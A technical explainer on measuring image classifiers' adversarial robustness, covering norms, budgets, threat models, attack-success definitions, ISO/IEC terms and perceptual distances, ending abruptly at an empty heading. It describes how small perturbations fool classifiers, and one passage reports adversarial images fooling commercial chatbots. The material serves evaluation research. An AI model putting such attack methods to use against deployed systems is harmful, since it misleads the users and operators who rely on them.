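# Measuring how stable machine-learning models are under small input changes that people would not notice

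## What is measured and why

A machine-learning model is stable under small input changes if it keeps its answer when someone alters the input by an amount that people would hardly see or hear. Researchers mostly call this property adversarial robustness, and ordinary models have very little of it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe an image network that gets 94.78% of unaltered test pictures right, a figure known as its clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy, the share it still gets right when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to about 3% of its range, is zero.

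The model under test is most often a classifier, which assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. ImageNet is a larger collection with 1,000 classes, and at the usual input size each picture is 150,528 numbers. The classifier computes a score for each class from these numbers and outputs the class with the highest score.

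A picture stored as 3,072 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the top score, and a picture that crosses it gets a new label. Measuring stability means finding out whether a small change can move a picture across this boundary.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that very small changes to a correctly classified photograph can make a network misclassify it, and that such changes are easy to find. In the paper's best-known pictures, the network labels a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though people see no ostrich and hardly any alteration. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Other networks with a different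 design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered pictures. Random noise caused far fewer errors.

Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces the weakness to earlier work, in 2004, on fooling simple spam filters. It also credits Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering much the same search method in 2013.

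*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to small input changes largely because they behave linearly. Earlier guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change each number by at most ε, the score rises most when every number moves by the full ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights, ignoring sign. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels in a picture, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

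For a CIFAR-10 picture and a limit of 8/255, the worst-case change shifts a linear model's output by about 96 times the average weight size. If the signs of the changes were random and the weights all the same size, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 1.7 times the weight size, so random noise is a poor test of worst-case stability. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Under the worst-case change, with a limit of a quarter of the brightness range, its error rate rose to 99% on digits that people could still read.

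It is less clear how far this linear explanation applies to deep networks. Many of them are made of linear pieces joined together, and if the strict version were right, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This contradicts the strict version, although the effects of many small input changes can still add up when the network's response is not a straight line.

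A newer account applies the same arithmetic to features inside the network. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that an attacker changes many overlapping features slightly and the interference adds up on the one that matters. In small artificial models, they found that changing either overlap or robustness changed the other. In a real image network, they could test only one direction, using an indirect measure of overlap. Having more features than dimensions is common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a widely used image network that computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions.

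Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation instead. They estimate that the inputs a standard network confidently assigns to a CIFAR-10 class span about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural pictures of that class span roughly 20. A region that large comes close to every picture. No explanation is generally accepted, but an evaluator can measure the weakness without choosing one.

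### Norms and pixel units

"Small" needs a number. The perturbation, written δ, is the altered input minus the original, entry by entry, and an ℓp norm turns that list into a single size. Two norms dominate the field:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one value.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares and take the root.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size that an evaluation allows.

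Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software commonly divides these values by 255, so they run from 0 to 1 and one step is 1/255, or about 0.004. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows each value to change by up to eight steps in either direction. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because values cannot go below 0. All 3,072 values can change at once, each in its own direction.

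An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all values, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. With a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change every value by about 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale, or change a single value by 127. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 allowed under an ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Robust accuracies measured under different norms are therefore not comparable, even on the same pictures.

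A few perturbation budgets have become customary. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers: 98 CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ 8/255, 20 CIFAR-10 models at ℓ2 0.5, 38 CIFAR-100 models at 8/255 and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255. Shared budgets make scores comparable, but an experiment is needed to establish whether people miss a change of eight steps out of 255.

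Any reported ε should also come with the scale of the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion of pixel values. On a 0-to-1 scale, the same step is about 0.004. Anyone who copies an ε from one codebase to another without checking the conversion may be testing a different size of change.

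### Threat models

An evaluator has to specify a threat model in advance, and the perturbation budget is only part of it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that usually matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless. The attacker's capabilities cover what they may change in an input and by how much. These limits determine the perturbation set, which is all the altered versions of an input that the evaluation permits.

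Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its internal weights, and can compute how to change each pixel to do the most harm. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs, or may build adversarial examples on a different model and hope they also fool the target. Vassilev and colleagues call any attacker in between gray-box, for example one who knows the network's design but not its weights.

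Black-box attacks can also fool commercial systems. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples of altered images submitted to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces. In one example, all three models described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. Because the examples were selected, they show that the weakness exists in such models but not how often it occurs.

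Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume an attacker with full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack with the same permitted changes, but the converse does not hold. They also insist on a threat model even when security is not a concern, because a claim without one, such as "This model is robust", is too vague to refute. The claim "No ℓ2 perturbation up to 1.5 changes the answer" can be refuted by a single counterexample, but not by an attack that exceeds the limit.

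### Two purposes, and why their bounds differ

One reason to measure stability is security. Somebody may gain from causing a wrong answer, and the model's operator wants to know how hard that is. The other reason is to test whether the model uses the features that people use. If people cannot notice a change, everything they rely on to recognise the object is still there, so a model that changes its answer must have responded to something else.

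Attackers often don't need to hide their changes from people. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers must keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but can crop the video obviously because viewers will tolerate it. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over rather than alter it subtly.

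Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what limits them. Some must make an indistinguishable change, and others need only preserve the content of a given input. Attackers who can choose any input may still have to avoid suspicion or deliver a payload, such as working malware, and some attackers face no limit at all. The incidents that Vassilev and colleagues collect mostly involve attackers with looser limits. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, by methods including masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In another case, researchers checked 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

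Small-budget scores still have some use for security. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp limits match real threats badly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That seems right if the attacker can make fine changes to the input and has some way to find changes that work. A good score is much weaker evidence about security. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had resisted every attack within its ℓ∞ budget. They changed only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits stayed legible, and the model classified none of them correctly.

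The case for the feature test rests largely on an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They picked a random wrong class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class, and relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the pictures look mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, all pictures from the same class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still reached 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have carried patterns that people do not see but that help to classify real photographs. Ilyas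 and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features.

According to Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, training on adversarial examples makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together. But some adversarial examples work through what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. A changed answer therefore shows that the model departed from human judgement, but not that it had learned a useful hidden pattern.

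A high robustness score is limited evidence that a model relies on the same features as people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the pictures built to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time, which is chance. The majority view of other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0–86.8% accuracy. Using pictures designed to make models disagree exaggerates the gap, but 17 other robust models, not used to design the pictures, agreed with participants only 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable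 correlation* (2025) also found that nine robust models were no more similar than ordinary models to recorded brain activity in the visual areas V4 and IT.

The two purposes can call for different bounds on the same model. For security, the bound depends on the attacker's situation, and it may allow large, plainly visible changes while restricting what the attacker knows. For the feature test, the bound depends on human perception, so the change must be too small for observers to notice. White-box access suits this test because the aim is to find any failure that exists. A budget of 8/255 might be far too tight for a copyright filter and too loose for a claim about invisible changes.

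### The steps of an evaluation

Once the purpose is settled, the evaluator specifies which output has to stay the same and over which set of perturbations. The evaluator then chooses a distance measure, preferably one that tracks what people see or hear, and sets a bound on that distance. If the claim concerns perception, the evaluator tests the bound on people. The evaluator also checks that the altered inputs still deserve their original labels, because changing an answer is not a mistake when the correct answer has changed. Attacks search the perturbation set for failures, and each failure they find lowers the estimate of robust accuracy. Proofs establish, for particular inputs, that no permitted change alters the answer. Natural shift, such as new cameras or places, requires a separate comparison because no small perturbation bound represents it. The report then gives the score together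 with the threat model, units and attacks behind it.

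## Stating the property to be tested

An evaluator has to turn "the model keeps its answer" into a statement that a single altered input can refute. Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to an input x, and ‖δ‖ for the size of a perturbation δ in the chosen norm. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the usual definition of stability at one input:

f is stable at x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

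The property is local, meaning that it concerns only x and the inputs near it. It does not depend on the correct label, y, so a model that classifies a picture of a cat as a dog can still be stable at that picture. A proof of stability would then show that the model classifies the nearby inputs as dogs too.

Robust accuracy adds the missing condition:

robust accuracy at ε = the probability that f(x) = y and f is stable at x.

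At ε = 0 this is the clean accuracy. It cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation a smaller one allows.

### Minimum distortion and the Lipschitz bound

Instead of fixing ε, an evaluator can measure how far an input is from a different answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the minimum distortion, written here as Δ(x), as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer at x. The model is stable at x exactly when the budget is below Δ(x), so robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model gets right and whose minimum distortion is greater than ε. An evaluator who knew Δ(x) for the whole test set could plot robust accuracy as a curve against ε, on which a single published score is one point.

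Some studies, such as *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), average the minimum distortion over all inputs. This average can rank two models differently than robust accuracy does. Suppose both models classify four pictures correctly. The first has a minimum distortion of 0.4 on every picture, and the second has 0.1 on two pictures and 0.6 on the other two. The first has the better average, 0.4 against 0.35, but at a budget of 0.5 its robust accuracy is zero and the second model's is 50%.

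Attacks and proofs approach the minimum distortion from opposite sides. Any perturbation that changes the answer bounds it from above, since the smallest such perturbation cannot be larger than the one found. A bound from below has to cover every perturbation at once. The simplest one uses a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a function can change. Let g(x) be the margin, the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, a perturbation smaller than g(x)/L cannot use up the lead:

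Δ(x) ≥ g(x) / L.

Weng and colleagues prove a slightly finer version, which uses a separate constant for each rival class and takes the smallest resulting ratio as the bound. They also require L to hold only within some radius R of x. This local constant is usually smaller than a global one and so gives a larger bound, but the bound can then never exceed R.

The value of L depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. L is calculated from the gradient, which lists the slope of the margin with respect to each input number. For ℓ2 perturbations, L is the greatest Euclidean length of the gradient in the region. For ℓ∞ perturbations, L is the greatest sum of the slopes' absolute values in the region.

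If a picture has a margin of 2 and L is 10, for example, its minimum distortion is at least 0.2. Suppose an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.35 that changes the answer. The model is then stable at this picture for a budget of 0.1 and unstable for a budget of 0.5, but its stability for a budget of 0.3 is unknown.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

The stability formula compares the model's new answer with its old one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found two other comparisons in the literature. Let x′ be the altered input, and let c(x) and c(x′) be the true labels of the original and the altered input. An attack succeeds

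- by prediction change, if f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- by corrupted instance, if f(x′) ≠ c(x), the original's true label;
- by error region, if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), the altered input's own true label.

When the model is right about the original and the alteration leaves the true label alone, all three compare the new answer with the same label and must agree. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider them nearly equivalent in practice for this reason, provided that the classifier is accurate and the perturbations are small. They come apart when either condition fails:

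| Case | Model's answer | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | cat → dog | cat → cat | success | success | success |
| Mistake that stays | dog → dog | cat → cat | no | success | success |
| Mistake put right | dog → cat | cat → cat | success | no | no |
| Model follows a real change | cat → dog | cat → dog | success | success | no |
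| Model misses a real change | cat → cat | cat → dog | no | no | success |

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the question of whether a misclassified input should itself be considered adversarial if one of its neighbours is classified correctly. The minimum distortion of a misclassified input is zero under the corrupted-instance definition, because the model is already wrong without any change to the input, but positive under the prediction-change definition.

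The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions can give opposite results for the same model. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) consider strings of bits whose label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, and a model that has learned the rule perfectly changes its output to match. An attacker who can flip one bit therefore succeeds on every input under the corrupted-instance definition, but never succeeds under the error-region definition, because the model is never wrong.

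The same classifier can look very stable or very fragile depending on the definition. Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on rules that output "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule has two bits on its list, the learned rule has those two and 18 more, and the inputs are random strings. The learned rule almost always outputs "no". An attacker needs ten flips on average to change its prediction, since about half of its 20 bits are 0 and all of them must become 1. The attacker needs 7.75 flips on average to make the prediction differ from the true label of the original input. Reaching a string that the learned rule gets wrong takes only about one flip, because the attacker just has to set the two bits on the true rule's list to 1 and the learned rule will still output "no".

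Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. both prefer the error-region definition, which is in principle the best account of a mistake. But it requires the true label of every altered input, and a test set supplies labels only for the originals. Most work therefore uses the original label, as in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026). The robust accuracy formula does too. If the model assigns the label y to every permitted version of an input, it also assigns y to the unaltered version, so it is both correct and stable there. Robust accuracy is thus one minus the share of inputs on which a corrupted-instance attack can succeed. Using the original label is a sound substitute for the error-region definition only if no change within the bound alters the true label, which must be checked separately.

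The substitute stops making sense when the bound is too wide. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that if the permitted regions around the data points overlap enough to join into one, only a model that always gives the same answer can avoid every corrupted-instance failure. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that if an attacker may turn any input into any other, the best possible model by this measure is a constant one.

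### Why stability needs accuracy beside it

A classifier that labels everything "cat" is useless, but it is stable at every input for every budget, and its minimum distortion is infinite. Fawzi and colleagues mention this case in a footnote to their 2015 paper. Their main example is a linear classifier that is perfectly accurate but unstable. The pictures are square and contain either one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is made very slightly brighter in the vertical class and very slightly darker in the horizontal class. The classifier can get every picture right by adding up the pixels, without using the direction of the line. But undoing the slight brightening takes the picture to the decision boundary, so an attacker needs only a small change when the difference in brightness is small.

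Robust accuracy reveals the flaw in a constant classifier only if the classes are balanced. With ten equally common classes, the classifier's robust accuracy is 10% at any ε, the same as its clean accuracy. But if 99% of the programs in a test set are harmless, a detector that calls every program harmless has a robust accuracy of 99%.

Robust accuracy alone also doesn't show why a model fails. One model might have 95% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, and another 52% and 50%. Perturbations lower the first model's accuracy by 45 points and the second's by only two, but the second was already wrong about nearly half of the pictures without them. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) object to training penalties that are meant to improve stability but compare the output with the true label. Such a penalty also applies to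 a network that is stable but wrong, so it mixes stability with correctness. They would compare the output with the network's own current output instead. An evaluation can separate the two by reporting clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, and the share of stable inputs as well if the claim is about stability alone.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, derives a formula for how accuracy and stability combine. It concerns one given perturbation of each input and not the worst one. If A is the clean accuracy and S the share of answers that stay the same, the share of correct answers afterwards is

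A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S).

The second term counts wrong answers that the perturbation corrects. A model with 90% accuracy and 80% stability has 74% accuracy after perturbation. For a model with 40% accuracy, raising stability from 60% to 90% lowers the result from 48% to 42%, because more of its wrong answers stay wrong. Liu states the formula for any number of classes that are equally common in both the data and the predictions. But the formula requires two classes and perturbations that flip right and wrong answers equally often, since with three classes a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer. Greater stability does not lower worst-case robust accuracy in this way, because the perturbation set includes the unaltered input, so an initial mistake counts as a failure even if a perturbation corrects it.

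### The ISO/IEC vocabulary

An evaluator who works to a standard will meet these ideas under slightly different names. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), numbered 24029-2, covers mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour and has terms for four properties:

- Stability is how far the output stays the same when the inputs change.
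- Sensitivity is how far the output varies when the inputs change. It suits networks that output a quantity, and the requirement is usually a limit on the variation.
- Relevance is the ranking of the inputs by their influence on the output. A check might ask whether a network recognises a vehicle mainly by the pixels that show its wheels.
- Reachability applies to a network that controls something step by step, and concerns the states it can lead to. For a system that keeps aircraft apart, the requirement would be that no sequence of its actions ends in a collision.

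Stability in this sense can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether the variation stays under a threshold, or an open one, such as how large the largest stable domain is. The first corresponds to stability at a fixed ε and the second to the minimum distortion. ISO/IEC require the criterion to hold over a whole domain of inputs, not just for a set of examples from it. The domain can be as small as all rotations of one photograph by up to five degrees. Two networks are comparable only if they perform the same task and the evaluator applies the same criterion to the same domain.

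A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative, which is the reverse of what the definition implies. Anyone who uses the term should rely on the definition rather than the note.

Stability and sensitivity can give very different results for the same network. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, and used the program Marabou to check which properties held at each test picture. One network, trained to limit how fast its output changes, kept its output within the allowed distance on 100% of the pictures but kept the correct class on only 34%. On a set of traffic signs, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Part of the gap may be ordinary misclassification, because the class property required the correct label. But a small change in the scores can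 also change the predicted class if the top two scores are even closer together, so limiting how much the output varies does not guarantee a stable class.

Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (2025), is a draft on statistical testing. It defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations", which is close to the formula at the start of this section. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, and the wording may still change.

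Robustness has a broader meaning in these documents. The draft describes it as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", and ISO/IEC's original proposal for Part 2 has "under any conditions". No evaluation can cover every circumstance. The draft divides robustness into robustness inside the domain that the system was built for and robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. Adversarial robustness is one kind of robustness inside the domain. The draft measures it as the share of inputs that the system misclassifies at a fixed maximum perturbation, which is one minus robust accuracy, as estimated by an attack.

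A result at 8/255 therefore supports a claim of stability under that perturbation set and, if measured against correct labels, a claim of adversarial robustness. It does not show that the model is "robust" in the broad sense. One method in the draft for assessing broad robustness measures how far performance drops under difficult conditions and treats a smaller drop as greater robustness. By this measure, a classifier that gives every input the same label would count as highly robust, because altering the test pictures cannot lower its accuracy.

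### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

All of these quantities can be worked out by hand for a linear classifier. Suppose one takes a CIFAR-10 picture, with values between 0 and 1, multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results and a constant to get a score. A positive score means class A and a negative score class B. Suppose the picture belongs to class A and scores 0.5, which is also its margin, and that none of its values is within eight steps of 0 or 1, so an attacker can change every value by the full budget.

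With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, the attacker moves every value by the full budget in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, so all 3,072 together lower it by 0.964. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.464, and the answer changes to B.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the changes sum to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.000314 × √3072, or about 0.017. The margin of 0.5 is almost 29 standard deviations, so the chance that such noise changes the answer is below one in 10¹⁷⁹ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms. An attack can still change the answer because the worst-case sum is √3072, or about 55, standard deviations.

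More generally, Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015 that linear classifiers with d inputs tolerate random noise about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation, measured in ℓ2. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended this to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary curves only slightly, and found that the estimates fitted trained deep networks well. They also studied an attacker who can search only a randomly chosen subspace of the inputs. With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum distortion, which is much smaller than the random noise required and can still be too small to notice.

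When Casadio and colleagues drew random points from the perturbation sets, every point satisfied the limit on output variation. But on the ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network, they could prove with Marabou that the limit held throughout the set for only 0.5% of the pictures. The failure rate under random perturbations is a legitimate property to measure, but it differs from stability over the whole set.

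In the linear example, the slopes are the same everywhere, so the Lipschitz bound equals the minimum distortion. For ℓ∞, L is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, 30.72, and the minimum distortion is 0.5 / 30.72 = 0.0163, or 4.15 steps out of 255. For ℓ2, L is the Euclidean length of the weights, 0.554, and the minimum distortion is 0.902. The classifier is therefore stable at this picture under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and under the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but unstable under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

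## Choosing a distance that tracks what people see

Testing a model on changes that people would not notice requires a distance that ranks changes as people do. Two altered pictures at the same distance from the original should look about equally different from it. Several perceptual distances are designed to do this, but most evaluations use ℓp norms, which have other advantages.

### Why ℓp norms became the default

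Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls norms "convenient to implement and to study mathematically". Most attacks build up a perturbation in small steps. Under an ℓ2 limit, the most damaging small step follows the gradient of the model's error. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the perturbation exceeds the limit ε, the attacker scales it down as a whole (ℓ2) or clips each value separately (ℓ∞). Norms also make results comparable, because two laboratories that use the same norm, pictures, pixel scale and ε search the same set of perturbations.

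Goodfellow and colleagues chose ℓ∞ in 2014 because an image file cannot store a change smaller than one brightness step, and they reasoned that a classifier should ignore such changes too. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this as "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", because people also respond to the number of pixels that change. The 2014 argument also covers only changes of less than one step, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight steps.

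In 2018, Goodfellow gave another argument, based on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The set includes a 7 and a 9 whose ℓ2 distance is only 3.21. Noise that changes every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range has an ℓ2 length of 7 but leaves the digits legible. An ℓ2 budget that permits this noise also permits turning that 7 into the 9. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 permits the noise but not the change to the 9, because the two images differ by 0.996 at some pixel. Goodfellow acknowledges that other norms can do better on other examples.

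*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used pixel norms. About half of the 27 used them because earlier papers had, about a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

### How norms depend on image size

If each of n values changes by ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√n. For a 32 × 32 colour picture and a change of 8/255, the length is 1.74, as given earlier. For a 224 × 224 colour picture and a change of 4/255, the length is 4/255 × √150,528, or 6.09. Each value in the larger picture changes half as much, but the perturbation is 3.5 times as long because there are 49 times as many values.

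The same ℓ2 budget is stricter on a larger picture. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of only a third of a brightness step per value on a 224 × 224 picture, compared with 2.3 steps on CIFAR-10. Dividing the ℓ2 length of the change by √n, where n is the number of values in the picture, gives the typical change per value, which can be compared across image sizes. An ℓ∞ limit does not depend on image size, but under it, changing one pixel counts the same as changing every pixel by that amount.

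### Norms fail in both directions

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that the usual norm limits do not match perception, because they exclude some changes that people miss and include some that they notice.

Norm limits exclude some changes that people would not notice, such as slight shifts and rotations. When an edge moves by a pixel, dark and bright values swap along its length, so the norms are large even though the picture looks the same. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10-sized examples, a dog that a network classified as a cat after a small shift and rotation, and a horse that it classified as a truck. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 of the full range. The ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual budget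 of 0.5, so an evaluation within the usual budgets would not include such pictures.

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants to show that the limits also include too much. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool a network, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. For the digits, a member of the team made the misleading versions by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible. The table gives the share of correct labels.

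| Limit | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4–5% of pixels changed (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 distance of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Pictures at the same ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance can therefore look very different. But these limits are loose by current standards. The ℓ2 limit is 12 times the usual 0.5, and the ℓ∞ limit is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that misleading people may be impossible under lower limits. The studies also tested only whether people could still name the object. Sen and colleagues point out that people notice a change well before it affects what they think the picture shows.

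### Allowing for texture and colour

Norms give every pixel the same weight. Borji (2022) objects in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that edges and eye-catching regions matter more to people, and that a small perturbation is easier to notice on a sketch because a sketch has no background texture. Added noise is harder to see in grass or fur than in a clear sky because the variation already present hides it, an effect known as masking.

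The structural similarity index, SSIM, takes some account of masking. It compares two pictures x and y in small windows and averages the results. In its usual form, the score for one window is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

Here μ is the average brightness, σ is its standard deviation, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places. The first factor compares brightness, the second compares contrast and structure, and identical windows score 1. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the score stable when the other terms are close to zero.

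Suppose noise moves every value in a window by 8/255, up or down at random. With the usual constant, C₂ = 0.0009 on a 0-to-1 scale, the second factor falls to about 0.48 if the original window is perfectly flat, but only to about 0.99 if its brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of the noise are the same in both windows.

A just-noticeable-difference map uses the brightness and texture around each pixel to estimate the smallest change that observers would detect there. If this threshold is two steps in the sky and ten in the grass, a change of six steps is three times the threshold in the sky but well below it in the grass. The thresholds depend on the screen and the viewing distance. Many changes that are invisible individually can also form a visible pattern together.

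A pixel norm counts a step of red, green or blue equally, although the eye does not respond equally to them. Colour-distance formulas such as CIEDE2000 correct for this by first converting colours to a space in which equal distances look roughly equal. They compare single colours, so they need to be combined with another measure to account for texture.

SSIM is still not safe to use as the only limit. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.36 between the horse and its shifted, rotated copy. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. A portrait of Judi Dench with Daniel Craig's face swapped in scored 0.95 against the original.

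### LPIPS, a distance computed by a network

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares the internal responses of an image network to two pictures. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the responses at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of responses to length 1.
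3. Divide each layer's responses by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list, φ(x), for each picture and take the ℓ2 distance, ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

The original version of LPIPS also multiplies the responses by weights learned from human judgements of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out. An LPIPS value therefore depends on both the version and the network. Distances computed with AlexNet, an early image network, tend to be about twice those computed with the newer ResNet-50.

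### What observers' judgements show

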